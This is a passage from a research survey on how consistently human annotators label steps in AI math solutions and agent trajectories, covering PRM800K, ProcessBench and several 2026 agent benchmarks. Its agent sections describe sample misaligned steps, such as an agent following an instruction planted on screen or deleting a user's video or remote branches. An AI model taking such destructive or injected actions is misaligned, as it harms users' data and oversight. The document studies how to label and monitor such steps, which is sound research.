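Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, compared the two kinds of feedback on grade-school word problems from the GSM8K dataset. Annotators saw the problem, a reference solution and a model's solution, and marked the first step that contained a major mistake, if there was one. A step counted as a major mistake if it stated something incorrect or if the solver would have to undo it to reach the right solution. The researchers then labelled all earlier steps correct, and that step and all later ones incorrect.

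Uesato and colleagues had to choose annotators carefully, even for grade-school problems. Candidates had to find the mistake in at least three of four test solutions, and only 21 of 91 joined the pool. The researchers later dropped the work of four of the 21, who had agreed with others less than 75 percent of the time on problems that two people labelled. The remaining annotators picked the same first wrong step in 92 percent of cases, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.915. The researchers acknowledge that these figures are slightly too high, because they measured agreement on the same problems they had used to filter the annotators.

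Agreement was worse on solutions that reached the right answer. Two annotators agreed 87 percent of the time on whether such a solution contained any mistake, but kappa was only 0.34. The low kappa partly reflects how few of these solutions had mistakes, but the annotators also rarely flagged the same solutions. For the model whose solutions were flagged most often, at least one annotator found a mistake in 31.7 percent of solutions, and both did in 7.9 percent. For the model flagged least often, the figures were 6.8 percent and zero.

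Uesato and colleagues suggest that mistakes are usually clear-cut in solutions with a wrong answer and subtler in solutions with a right one. In one example, a model works out that Tyrion uses six face masks a day, writes that "Tyrion goes out 6 face masks every day", and then doubles the number to get the correct total for two days. The researchers count this as a reasoning error, but an annotator could reasonably call it clumsy English. In another case, an annotator rejected a solution because of a blank step before the final answer, but the researchers would have accepted it.

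Step labels made little difference to final answers in this study but improved the reasoning. When reward models selected among candidate solutions, the error rate was 14.8 percent for a model trained on human-written solutions and 16.6 percent for one trained on final answers alone. Among solutions with correct answers, 12.4 percent of those from the best model trained directly on final answers contained reasoning mistakes, compared with 3.8 percent for the best process-based method.

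In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) found a clearer advantage for step labels, using harder problems and far more labels. Their reward model trained on step labels picked a correct solution for 78.2 percent of test problems, compared with 72.4 percent for one trained on outcomes. The two training sets were not directly comparable, but step labels also did better in a smaller controlled experiment, where the large reward model supplied the labels instead of people.

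### What the labels in PRM800K mean

Lightman and colleagues, who worked at OpenAI, released their labels as PRM800K. It contains about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to problems from MATH, a dataset of competition problems. Annotators chose between three labels:

- **Neutral:** the step is appropriate in context, reasonable and correct, and contains only computations that are easy to verify.
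- **Positive:** the step meets all of those conditions and also makes progress towards the solution.
- **Negative:** any other step.

A negative label can therefore mean that a step is correct but too hard to check within about 30 seconds, the limit given in the instructions. The meaning of "neutral" is less clear. The paper's main text describes it as a label for ambiguity that can cover "subtly misleading" steps, which hardly fits the definition above. *Error Typing for Smarter Rewards* (2025), which reuses the data to train another reward model, treats neutral steps as error-free but not optimal.

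In the phase that produced about 95 percent of the labels, annotators stopped at the first negative step. The researchers showed them the correct final answer, which could help them notice their own misunderstandings, but withheld reference solutions to avoid biasing them towards one method. Only 13.2 percent of the solutions in this phase ended correctly, because the researchers deliberately chose wrong solutions that their current reward model rated highly. Annotators could therefore usually tell from the final answer that the solution contained a mistake. That should have made the task easier, although convincing mistakes are presumably harder to find than ordinary ones.

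To join this phase, annotators had to match the researchers' labels on at least 75 percent of 30 test questions, which allowed up to seven mismatches. The researchers included more test questions during the work and removed annotators whose quality fell too low. These checks measured agreement with the researchers, and the paper doesn't report how often annotators agreed with one another. The 75 percent cutoff was only the minimum for admission, so it is a poor guide to the accuracy of a typical label.

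No later study appears to have relabelled a sample of PRM800K to check how many of its labels are right. Researchers have mostly used it as a standard for judging other labels. For example, *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) scores automatic labels by how well they match the human ones. *Error Typing for Smarter Rewards* comes closest to a check, because it removed samples where a person had marked a step negative but its own category labels showed no fault. This makes the training data more consistent, but an audit would need to examine those samples, because some may contain human mistakes or correct steps that were merely hard to verify.

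### ProcessBench

*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives more detail about how often annotators agreed. The benchmark has 3,400 solutions by twelve language models to problems ranging from grade school to mathematical Olympiads. The annotators had doctoral-level expertise in mathematics, had passed an exam and had completed training. They identified the earliest mistake in each solution or concluded that there was none.

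Annotators hesitated on the harder problems when they were unsure of the right approach, so the researchers gave them reference solutions, which Lightman and colleagues had chosen to withhold from their own annotators. Three annotators read each solution, and if they disagreed, the researchers added a fourth and then a fifth until three agreed. They discarded about 30 percent of solutions, nearly all because no three of the five annotators agreed.

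| | Grade school (GSM8K) | Competition (MATH) | Olympiad (OlympiadBench) | Olympiad (Omni-MATH) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First three annotators agreed, solution with a mistake | 66.7% | 59.4% | 52.8% | 47.8% |
| First three annotators agreed, solution without a mistake | 95.9% | 91.9% | 85.0% | 80.1% |
| Correct final answers reached through a faulty step | 3.5% | 18.8% | 32.2% | 51.8% |

Agreement falls as the problems get harder. It is also much lower for solutions with a mistake. This is partly because annotators who think a solution is correct all give the same answer, while those who think it is faulty must also choose the same step to agree. The average solution had between five and nine steps.

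The agreement figures cover only the solutions that Zheng and colleagues kept. Across all four sets, the first three annotators all agreed on about 66 percent of these. They had almost never all agreed on the discarded solutions, since a solution would normally have been kept if they had. Including the discarded solutions lowers the figure to about 46 percent, even though the annotators had doctoral-level expertise and a reference solution.

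In fewer than 1 percent of cases, the annotators settled on "no mistake" although the final answer did not match the reference. Unless the reference was wrong, every annotator who gave that verdict had missed a mistake. Zheng and colleagues could find and remove these cases because a mathematical problem usually has a known answer.

Labeling by outcome alone would mark every solution in the last row of the table as correct. On the hardest set, just over half of the correct final answers came from solutions with a faulty step. The exact share is uncertain because the discarded solutions might have had a different proportion of mistakes, but the rise from 3.5 percent is too large to result from a few doubtful labels.

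### Steps after the first mistake

Suppose a solver calculates that x is 2 when it should be 3, and then correctly doubles the 2 to get 4. The doubling is valid arithmetic on a wrong value, so annotators could justify labeling that step correct or incorrect. Zheng and colleagues say they ask only about the earliest mistake because of this kind of ambiguity, and many later datasets also label only the first error.

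Researchers who want a label on every step need a rule for labeling the steps after the first error. The table shows how three possible rules would label a ten-step solution in which step 3 is wrong and steps 4 to 10 follow validly from it.

| Rule | Correct | Incorrect | No label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at the first mistake | 2 | 1 | 7 |
| Carry the mistake forward | 2 | 8 | 0 |
| Judge each step's own reasoning | 9 | 1 | 0 |

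Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) told annotators of *Hard2Verify*, a benchmark of Olympiad-level solutions, to mark a step incorrect if it builds on an earlier mistake. In their example, a solver writes 1 + 1 = 3 and then adds 5 to get 8, and both steps are marked incorrect. Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2026) are more lenient in *AudioProcessBench*, a benchmark of reasoning about sound recordings. They count a later step as wrong only if it makes a new error, treats the earlier one as fact or actively reinforces it. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025), a study of logic puzzles, has a separate label for errors that a step inherits. Fan and colleagues also needed an error-propagation rule for agent steps.

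The choice affects agreement as well as the number of errors. Suppose one annotator puts the first mistake at step 3 of the ten, another puts it at step 4, and both mark every later step as wrong too. They agree on nine of the ten labels, with a kappa of 0.74, although they disagree about where the solution went wrong. Because a single judgement fills in many labels under a rule like this, agreement per step can look much better than agreement on the mistake itself.

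Stopping at the first mistake also works badly when solvers correct themselves, as newer models often do. *Beyond the First Error* (2025) therefore distinguishes error propagation, where later steps build on the flaw, from error cessation, where the solver recovers from it. Agents recover similarly when they mistype a command, read the error message and try again. If the annotator stopped at the typing error, nobody would label the steps after the recovery, including any that went beyond what the user wanted. Potato's *Process Supervision (PRM Labeling)*, the manual for an annotation tool, still offers stopping at the first error as the default for labelling an agent's steps.

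### Noticing a mistake and locating it

Two studies from autumn 2026 measured separately whether annotators agree that a solution is faulty and whether they agree on where the fault is. In *Scaling Mathematical Proof Supervision from Structured Textbooks* (Fang, Hua and colleagues, 2026), two experts independently judged 180 AI-written solutions to university-level problems, most of them proofs. They agreed on whether to accept a solution 89.4 percent of the time (kappa 0.771). But when both rejected a solution, they named the same first mistake in only 52.8 percent of cases, or 76.9 percent if a difference of one step counted as a match.

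*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar drop in physics, where the question is also usually clear. In a pilot, six annotators judged 18 AI-written solutions to very hard problems. On average, pairs of annotators agreed 93 percent of the time about the final answer and 86 percent about whether the reasoning contained an error, but only 43 percent about the exact step. Counting choices one step apart as agreement raised this to 64 percent.

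Exploratory reasoning, where a solver tries an approach and then abandons it, caused the most disagreement in their discussions. Yeadon and colleagues settled this with a rule that a false claim made while exploring is an error, but trying and dropping an approach is not. Annotators of agents face the same problem when an agent opens the wrong file and then closes it.

For the main study, Yeadon and colleagues compared physicists' labels with those from a debate between two AI models. When both named a faulty step, they chose the same one 51 percent of the time, against about 15 percent expected by chance. The lead author settled the differences without seeing which side had proposed which label. Step labels are most useful when a solution reaches a correct answer through faulty reasoning, because checking the answer would not reveal the error. Only 24 of the 237 solutions were of this kind,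 and the lead author's ruling decided the label for 16 of them.

The answer keys were also sometimes wrong. Yeadon and colleagues closely reviewed 99 questions from the source benchmark and found 16 whose official answer was incorrect or physically impossible.

*LeanPRM* (2026) labelled the steps of mathematical proofs without human annotators by using Lean, a language in which a computer can verify each step. An AI model then read 100 of the proofs without seeing the labels, and found no error in 20 of the 47 labelled incorrect. Some steps were sound mathematics that had failed only in their Lean translation, so the paper filtered out proofs whose first failure came from the translation. Lean also checks only whether a step is valid, so it can't be used to judge whether a user wanted an agent to delete a folder.

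### How filtering raises agreement

Reported agreement depends heavily on what researchers do before measuring it. They may discard contested solutions, drop annotators who disagree with the rest, select easy items in advance, or let annotators see each other's answers.

Zhao and colleagues had two AI models label every step, then grouped the solutions by how far the models agreed. Two people afterwards checked 200 solutions from the group where the models agreed completely, and they agreed with each other on where the errors were more than 95 percent of the time. Those solutions were probably among the clearest in the dataset, so the figure can't be applied to the ones on which the models disagreed.

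In *LSR-Ben*, a benchmark of scientific and logical reasoning (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), when the three annotators disagreed, each saw the others' labels and reasons and could change their own, over up to two rounds. The researchers then discarded about 15 percent of the solutions, mostly because there was no majority or because annotators had found no mistake behind a wrong answer. All three annotators agreed on 76.4 percent of the rest, or about 65 percent counting the discarded solutions as disagreements. Discussion can correct an oversight, but it can also lead an annotator who was right to give way to two who were wrong. Either change raises the agreement figure.

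Some studies use disagreement between annotators to decide which labels to discard or redo. *MathDebugger* (2025), a study of errors in synthetic mathematical data, excluded the work of any annotator who matched the consensus less than 90 percent of the time. *ProJudge* (2025), which covers several scientific subjects, had solutions relabeled when the first labels differed significantly.

| Study | What annotators had to agree on | Agreement | Filtering or discussion beforehand |
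|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Positions of errors, two annotators | Over 95% | Only solutions on which two AI models agreed |
| Uesato and colleagues | First mistake, two annotators | 92% | Removed annotators with low agreement and ambiguous problems |
| Sun and colleagues | First mistake or none, three annotators | 76% | Discussion, then about 15% of solutions discarded |
| Zheng and colleagues | First mistake or none, three annotators | 66% | About 30% of solutions discarded |
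| Fang and colleagues | First mistake, two annotators who both found one | 53% | None |
| Yeadon and colleagues | Exact step, pairs among six annotators | 43% | None |

The studies with the least filtering report the lowest agreement, but filtering doesn't explain the whole difference, because grade-school problems are much easier than university proofs and three people are less likely to be unanimous than two. The effect of filtering is clearest within ProcessBench, where the same annotators' rate of unanimous agreement drops from 66 to 46 percent when the discarded solutions are included.

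These filters are reasonable ways to build a cleaner answer key, but a developer who wants to know how far to trust one person's label on the next step needs the agreement rate from before filtering. Discarding disputed items also changes what a benchmark tests. If annotators had disagreed about the agent that deleted the remote branches, a rule like ProcessBench's could have removed that step. A monitor's score on the remaining steps would then not show how it handles requests that people interpret differently.

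## Agreement studies on single agent actions

Agent steps often lack the shared rules that annotators use to check steps in mathematical solutions. The most direct evidence on how well people agree about agent steps comes from a handful of studies published in 2026. Only Ning and colleagues ask whether a step serves the user's task. The others ask whether a step was correct, safe or wasteful, or what kind of behaviour it was. The figures from these other studies help explain why annotators disagree, but they don't measure agreement about intent.

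### Judging whether a step serves the task

Ning and colleagues had three annotators independently label 2,264 steps from 558 trajectories of computer-use agents. For each step, the annotators saw the user's task, everything the agent had done so far, the screen before the action, the action itself and the screen right after it. They marked the step either as aligned, meaning roughly a harmless and genuine attempt to advance the task, or as one of three kinds of misalignment. The three kinds were following an instruction planted on the screen (562 steps), doing something harmful by mistake (210) and doing something irrelevant to the task (228). A majority vote settled disagreements.

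The annotators reached a Fleiss's kappa of 0.84. Given how common each label is, this implies that two annotators agreed on about 92 percent of steps if kappa was calculated only on whether a step was aligned or misaligned, or about 90 percent if they also had to choose the same kind of misalignment.

Most of the remaining disputes were about how severe a harm was. The written guideline tells annotators to mark a step as harmful if it causes, or reasonably risks causing, a leak, damaged data or a loss of service that the user did not want, but it doesn't say how large the risk must be. If an agent loosens a file's permissions so that it can edit the file, one annotator may see ordinary preparation and another a security risk, even though they agree on what the agent did and why.

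Annotators can disagree about how severe a step is and still agree that it is misaligned. If an agent changes a minor setting in an unrelated program, one annotator may call the step harmful and another irrelevant, but both think it should not have happened. A developer who only wants to know which steps to block can ignore that disagreement. The dispute about file permissions matters more to that developer, because one annotator would let the step through.

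### Why ordinary steps would probably produce less agreement

Several features of the study could have raised its kappa of 0.84, most clearly the large share of misaligned steps, at 44 percent. If the annotators made mistakes independently and equally often on aligned and misaligned steps, their 92 percent agreement implies that each was wrong about 4 percent of the time. With the same error rate, their kappa would fall to about 0.50 if only 5 percent of the steps were misaligned.

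Ning and colleagues also added many of the misaligned steps deliberately, because agents seldom do serious harm by mistake during ordinary tasks. In the trajectories they collected from existing benchmarks, they found 158 misaligned steps that came from the agent's own mistakes, and only about a sixth of those were harmful. They therefore created most of their 210 harmful steps by inserting deviations into otherwise normal trajectories.

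To create examples of unintended behaviour, the researchers gave a language model 13 templates, such as deleting a file or stopping a running program. For each task, the model picked the template that would produce the most realistic and severe unintended behaviour, and chose a point where the agent might plausibly make that mistake. The researchers then carried out the action, replayed the whole trajectory and discarded results that did not look realistic. In one example, the agent deleted the user's video after extracting the subtitles.

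A mistake chosen partly for its severity should be easier to recognise than an ordinary one. The instruction in the video example was also clear enough that nobody would think the user wanted the file gone. However, the researchers know which step they altered when they insert a deviation, so they could measure accuracy by checking the annotators' labels against it.

Before the three annotators began, another annotator removed uninformative steps, such as waiting or clicking on an empty part of the screen. This filtering may not have raised the kappa. Such steps count as aligned under the guideline, and if the annotators had followed it every time, leaving in 1,000 of them would have raised kappa slightly, to about 0.87. Removing them raised kappa only if people would have disagreed about them, for example over whether a click on a blank area was a harmless slip or a pointless action.

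The guideline settles many doubtful cases. Besides favoring "aligned", it lists types of action that are generally not misaligned, including navigation, set-up, attempts to recover from an error, and tidying up, such as closing a tab. Annotators could also choose "ambiguous", but they were instructed to avoid it if possible and to keep it for steps with no reasonable interpretation. As a result, three annotators who all doubt a step may still unanimously label it "aligned".

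Seeing the screen after the action probably helped the annotators as well, since it would have settled some disagreements about what the action did. A monitor that judges an action before it runs does not have this information.

These choices make sense for a benchmark, which needs enough misaligned steps and a usable label for each. The study shows that annotators can apply a definition of alignment consistently when most cases are fairly clear. It provides much less evidence on vague requests and routine sessions, where misaligned steps are rare and nobody has picked them for being easy to recognise.

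### Correct, neutral or harmful

Fan and colleagues collected more labels, but for a different question. They took 8,509 steps from 1,000 trajectories in which agents answered research questions, called software functions or served simulated customers. Two annotators independently labelled each step in a trajectory as correct and useful (+1), neutral (0), or incorrect or harmful (−1). All the annotators had at least an undergraduate degree in computer science and a year's experience with language models, and had passed a test and completed a tutorial. The two annotators for each trajectory agreed on 89.1 percent of steps, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.767, which implies that they would have agreed on about 53 percent by chance. They then discussed every disagreement until they reached a consensus.

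A step gets the neutral label if, for example, the agent follows a valid link but finds the page missing, or restates its plan without adding anything. Agents often have to try things to learn how an unfamiliar environment works, and Fan and colleagues did not want to penalise them for it.

Neutral steps can be difficult to identify. Fan and colleagues distinguish acceptable exploration (0) from redundant attempts that waste effort (−1) and from searches that have to be exhaustive (+1). An annotator looking at the fourth of six similar searches may find reasons for any of the three labels. The value of a search may also depend on whether the agent later uses what it found. Fan and colleagues give this as a reason AI models had particular trouble labelling neutral steps, and it presumably applies to people too.

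The overall agreement rate of 89.1 percent reveals little about how well the annotators handled the neutral label. About 5 percent of steps, roughly 450, ended up labeled neutral, while the annotators initially disagreed on about 930 steps. They could have disagreed about every neutral step and still reached that rate. Agreement figures for each label would show whether they did.

Under another rule, once an agent makes a mistake, every later step that depends on it also gets −1, until the agent corrects the mistake or moves on to something unrelated. If an agent misreads the date of a flight and then books a hotel for the wrong night, the booking gets −1 even if the agent used the hotel's website perfectly. This keeps annotators from arguing over each consequence of a mistake they have already identified. But it can also raise agreement per step, as in mathematics.

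The best AI model matched the human labels on 81.6 percent of steps, but it correctly identified the first error, or its absence, in only 65.8 percent of trajectories. The human agreement figure of 89.1 percent is also calculated per step, so the annotators probably agreed less often about where a trajectory first went wrong.

Some of these labels concern the user's wishes, but the scheme doesn't consistently measure intent. Fan and colleagues gave AI models a detailed prompt for applying the same labels. Under its rules, a step that carries out a specific user request should get +1 even if it departs from the overall objective, and most violations of the operator's instructions to the agent should get −1, whether or not the user would have objected. Two annotators who followed these rules could agree on a label while disagreeing about what the user wanted.

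### When annotators see suggested labels

In a pilot, Fan and colleagues found that many steps in the more complex tasks were ambiguous. Judging them took more mental effort, and annotators became less consistent. So they gave annotators the official solutions, along with labels from three AI models (DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5), and told them to verify each step independently rather than accept the models' labels at face value.

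The suggested labels make the 89.1 percent agreement harder to interpret, because two annotators who rely on the same suggestion will agree. Fan and colleagues reply that the annotators must have judged independently, since the final labels matched those of the three models only 66.9 to 72.1 percent of the time.

The reply shows that the annotators did not simply copy the models' labels, but following the models on a minority of steps would be enough to raise agreement. Suppose two annotators are sure about 80 percent of steps and undecided between two labels on the rest. Without suggestions, they would agree on about half of the doubtful steps by chance. If both follow the models' majority label on those steps, they agree on all of them, and overall agreement rises by ten percentage points. The final labels could still differ from each model's on about 30 percent of steps, because the annotators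 would overrule the models when they were sure of a different label.

Better evidence comes from a separate group of annotators, who relabelled 100 randomly chosen trajectories without seeing the models' suggested labels. They matched the original labels on 84.06 percent of steps. If chance agreement was about the same as before, kappa would be roughly 0.66. Fan and colleagues conclude that the suggestions probably made the work easier without introducing much systematic bias.

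That conclusion is plausible, since most of the labels evidently don't depend on the suggestions. Still, the share of steps with conflicting labels rose from 10.9 to 15.9 percent, an increase of nearly half. The true effect may be larger, because the new labels were compared with final labels that two people had already discussed. Those should contain fewer mistakes than one person's first attempt and so be easier to match.

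The check also cannot show whether the models' suggestions helped annotators or biased them, because annotators would agree more whether the suggestions led them to correct judgments or to the same mistakes. To tell these apart, researchers would need steps that they know the models judged wrongly, so they could count how often annotators accepted the error.

### Three questions about an agent's next step

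*AURA-Eval* (Shang, Androna and colleagues, 2026) is a useful comparison because its annotators answered different questions about similar material. The researchers stopped trajectories at points where the agent faced a risk and had language models write the agent's next thought and action. In one scenario, a smart-home agent is about to switch off several devices, including a refrigerator and a security camera. Three annotators from a trained pool of six labelled each item. They could read the full definitions as they worked but did not see AI models' labels.

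Annotators answered one of three questions about each item. For some items, they judged whether the action was safe. For others, they classified the agent's response as carrying out the request, asking for missing information, asking for confirmation, gathering information, proposing an alternative or refusing. For the rest, they rated how far the agent's thought recognised the risk, on a four-level scale from no recognition to an explicit prediction of what could go wrong.

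| Question | Items | Possible labels | All three annotators agreed | Raw agreement between pairs | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the action safe? | 84 | 2 | 83% | 88.9% | 0.759 |
| What type of response is it? | 77 | 6 | 70% | 78.4% | 0.729 |
| How far does the thought recognise the risk? | 82 | 4 | 50% | 63.8% | 0.512 |

Using six labels instead of two lowered raw agreement by about ten points but made little difference to alpha, because chance agreement also fell. The annotators did worst on risk recognition, which had only four labels, so the number of options was not the main problem.

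The difficulty more likely came from the boundaries between the levels. An agent that mentions a risky element as a fact gets a lower rating than one that treats it as a reason for concern. "The list includes a security camera" states a fact, while "I should check before turning off the camera" shows concern. But an annotator could reasonably place "the list includes a camera that protects the house" at either level. Alpha would probably also have been higher if Shang and colleagues had given near misses less weight.

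Shang and colleagues also report an overall alpha of 0.742, above the 0.667 that content analysts require for tentative conclusions. This figure is misleadingly high because it combines three sets of labels, and the calculation treats annotators as if they might have given a safety label to a question about risk recognition. That lowers the estimated chance agreement to about 0.11. The average of the three separate alphas, weighted by the number of items, is 0.67, but the separate values are more informative than either summary.

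The items were probably harder than a random sample, because the researchers deliberately included cases on which AI models had disagreed. All five models they used gave the same label on only 86 of the 243 items. The selection in MisActBench was roughly the opposite and favoured recognisable mistakes. The gap between MisActBench's kappa of 0.84 and this study's alpha of 0.759 for safety may therefore come from the choice of items rather than the skill of the annotators.

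Judging whether an action is safe is only part of judging whether it serves the user's intent. Shang and colleagues assess each action against the particular risk in its scenario, and regard safety as necessary but not sufficient for desirable behaviour. A refusal normally counts as safe, even if the user's request was reasonable. Annotators can therefore agree that an action was safe without considering whether the user wanted it.

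Shang and colleagues sampled 251 items and dropped eight. For four of these, the annotators could not reach a defensible label because the scenario contained no clear user request. The researchers removed those scenarios from the benchmark, along with others that had the same problem. They dropped the other four items because the action or thought fitted several labels equally well.

Seven of the eight came from the question about the type of response. If the annotators had disagreed on all seven, including them would have lowered raw agreement on that question from 78 to 72 percent. Only four of the 251 requests were unclear, but the scenarios came from an existing benchmark whose makers had written down the risk, and people who give agents real tasks have no reason to be so careful.

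### Defects that annotators can point to

Annotators can make some judgements from evidence visible in the trajectory, but others require them to work out what the agent should have done. *ProcCtrlBench* (He, Jia and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this difference can affect agreement. Its labels describe 200 complete trajectories of coding agents rather than single steps. They also concern the quality of the agent's work, not the user's intent, and an agent can waste a lot of effort while still doing exactly what the user wanted.

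Two annotators with experience of AI coding looked for 11 kinds of defect in each trajectory. They marked each one as absent, present, or excusable in context, and a third person settled disagreements. Before disagreements were settled, overall raw agreement was 83 percent and Cohen's kappa was 0.65, but agreement varied widely between defects. The table gives the results for five of them.

| Defect | Raw agreement | Kappa |
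|---|---|---|
| The agent repeats nearly the same call although nothing has changed | 89% | 0.77 |
| The agent never uses the result of a step | 86% | 0.72 |
| Parts of the system share so much information that their boundaries blur | 78% | 0.55 |
| A component only passes work along without adding anything | 76% | 0.52 |
| A suitable tool exists, but the agent has trouble finding or using it | 74% | 0.47 |

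The figures imply a chance agreement of about 0.5 for all five defects, so kappa falls because the annotators disagreed more often, not because some defects are more common than others. He and colleagues note that agreement was higher for defects that annotators could observe locally. An annotator can find two nearly identical calls by scrolling through the record. But to conclude that an agent neglected a suitable tool, the annotator has to imagine what a better agent would have done and decide why this one did not do it.

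Agreement about repeated calls was high, and higher than for any other defect, even though annotators had to consider the context and made the most exceptions for it. Running the same test twice is wasteful if nothing has changed, but sensible if the agent has edited the code in between. Annotators probably agreed because the trajectory shows whether the code changed.

Judgements of intent can fall into either group. An annotator could point to both the user's request and the agent's deletion of the video, but nothing in the trajectory shows which old branches the other user meant. The results from coding agents suggest that annotators would agree less about the branches, although He and colleagues did not test this.

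### What finer categories do to agreement

Researchers often want to know what kind of mistake an agent made as well as whether it made one. When they divide broad categories into narrower ones, raw agreement can only stay the same or fall, because two people who choose the same narrow category have also chosen the same broad one. Kappa could still rise, since chance agreement falls too, but people often find the narrower distinctions harder to apply.

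*How to Interpret Agent Behavior* (Gao, Sun et al., 2026) presents a set of categories for describing what agents do. Two of the researchers used 30 sentences from papers about agents to discuss unclear definitions, then independently classified 20 new sentences. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.87 for the ten broad types of action, such as planning or retrieving information, and 0.72 for the 46 narrower types within them.

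The evidence is weak because the two researchers classified only 20 sentences. These kappas probably mean that they agreed on 18 sentences for the broad types and 15 for the narrower ones, a difference of only three sentences. Other researchers had also already described the behaviour in these sentences, in terms such as "the planner accurately interprets user intent". Classifying these descriptions should be easier than reading a raw trajectory and deciding what the agent was doing. None of the categories concerns whether the behaviour served the user.

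*ATBench* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) is a larger example, with 1,000 artificial trajectories. Each trajectory is labeled safe or unsafe as a whole, with no labels for individual steps. The 497 unsafe ones are also labeled by where the risk came from (8 options), how the agent failed (14 options) and what harm resulted (10 options). Three graduate students independently classified 50 of the unsafe trajectories, and Li and colleagues compared their answers with the benchmark's own labels.

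On average, the students matched the benchmark's labels on 84.7 percent of trajectories for the source of the risk, 84.7 percent for the harm and 67.3 percent for the type of failure. The study calls these figures inter-annotator agreement, but they measure how often the students agreed with the reference labels. Two annotators who each match the reference 67 percent of the time could agree with each other on anywhere from about a third of the trajectories to all of them.

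The type of failure had the most options, and its categories also overlap. One covers acting on an ambiguous instruction without enough confirmation, and another covers flawed planning, which includes misinterpreting what the user wanted. The agent that deleted the remote branches could fit either, since it may have misunderstood the request and also failed to ask. Li and colleagues told annotators to choose the label most central to the chain of events, but people can reasonably differ about which mistake was central. Both labels imply that the agent should not have deleted the branches, so annotators would disagree only about why it went wrong.

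The researchers' review of the dataset shows a similar contrast. Two reviewers checked each trajectory, and a third settled any disagreement. They changed only 5 of the 1,000 safe or unsafe verdicts, but corrected at least one of the more detailed labels in 129 unsafe trajectories, about a quarter of the unsafe total. Reviewers starting from scratch might have agreed less often on the verdicts, because these reviewers were checking existing labels, and the software that generated the trajectories had planned in advance whether each one would be safe.

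It makes sense for annotators to decide first whether a step serves the user and then, if it doesn't, to say why. Researchers could report agreement on each question separately, because a single agreement figure for a detailed set of labels mixes disagreement about whether the agent should have acted with disagreement about how to describe its mistake.

### How the results compare

The studies differ in their labels, base rates and methods of choosing items, so the agreement values in the table can't be read as a ranking.

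| Study | What annotators judged | Does it measure intent? | Agreement | What probably affected the figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ning and colleagues | Whether a step was aligned or misaligned, and how | Yes, based on the written task | κ 0.84 | Recognisable mistakes; doubtful steps counted as aligned |
| Fan and colleagues | Whether a step was correct, neutral or harmful | Partly | 89.1%, κ 0.767 | Annotators saw labels from AI models; errors carried forward |
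| Shang and colleagues | Whether an action was safe | Partly, for one known risk | α 0.759 | Many difficult items |
| Shang and colleagues | Type of response | No | α 0.729 | Many difficult items; unclear requests dropped |
| Shang and colleagues | Recognition of risk in a thought | No | α 0.512 | Unclear boundaries between levels |
| He and colleagues | Defects in a whole trajectory | No | κ 0.47 to 0.77 | How visible each defect was |
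| Li and colleagues | Type of failure in a whole trajectory | Partly | 67.3% match with reference labels | Overlapping categories |
| Gao and colleagues | Behaviour described in a sentence | No | κ 0.87 (broad), 0.72 (narrow) | Only 20 sentences |

Annotators agree most when they can see the evidence and the guideline tells them how to treat it. They agree less when they must judge how serious a risk is, what an agent should have done instead, or which of several mistakes mattered most. Steps in ordinary use involve both kinds of judgement. Annotators can easily see an unrelated program open on the screen, but they have more difficulty identifying limits the user never mentioned.

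None of these studies measured agreement about intent on an unselected sample of steps from real use, but two of their results can be roughly adjusted to estimate it. If misaligned steps were rarer, the kappa of Ning and colleagues would fall from 0.84 to about 0.50. Removing the models' labels appears to lower the kappa of Fan and colleagues from 0.77 to about 0.66. A kappa between 0.5 and 0.7 is therefore a reasonable guess for trained annotators judging ordinary steps without suggestions, though vague requests could lower it.

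## Studies that ask which step made a task fail

Developers who debug agents often start from a failed task and ask which step was responsible. Most research on this question concerns multi-agent systems, in which several language-model agents share a task, usually under an orchestrator that makes the plan and instructs the others. The tasks tend to be questions with a known answer, so annotators rarely have to guess what the user wanted, and they disagree mainly about cause and effect.

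### The decisive error

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, introduced the usual definition. Let Z(τ) be 1 if a trajectory τ fails and 0 if it succeeds. Replace the mistaken action at step t with a correct one, keep the earlier steps as they were, and let the later ones change accordingly. Call the new trajectory τ′. The mistake at step t is a decisive error if

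Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ′) = 0

Saying that a step made a task fail is a counterfactual claim, because it concerns what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. If several mistakes qualify, the earliest counts as the cause.

A decisive error need not be a misaligned step. An agent that is trying to help can ruin the task if it consults last year's timetable by mistake. A misaligned step may also leave the task intact, as when the agent that deleted the user's video still produced the subtitle file. Agreement about decisive errors therefore shows how well people can trace what a step led to, but not whether they agree about intent. Annotators also have to trace what a step led to when they judge whether it had consequences the user would not have wanted.

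Whether a mistake counts as decisive depends heavily on what happens after it is corrected. Zhang and colleagues assume that the later actions also become correct. Taken literally, this makes nearly any mistake decisive if the task could still have succeeded when it was made. If the same agent instead continues with its usual weaknesses, fewer mistakes qualify, and whether a given mistake does may vary from one run to the next.

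Other studies use different definitions. In *AgentRx* (2026), annotators marked the earliest failure from which the agent did not recover. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) looks for the earliest step at which failure becomes inevitable, and does not blame a mistake that another agent still had the job of catching. If one agent invents a fact at step 4, and a second agent, whose job is to check facts, lets it through at step 6, this definition does not blame step 4. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (Yeh, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) allows several answers, counting every erroneous step that contributes to the failure and is not corrected later.

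| Definition | Step responsible |
|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 4 |
| *AgentRx* | 4 |
| Chen and colleagues | 6 |
| Yeh and colleagues | 4, and probably 6 |

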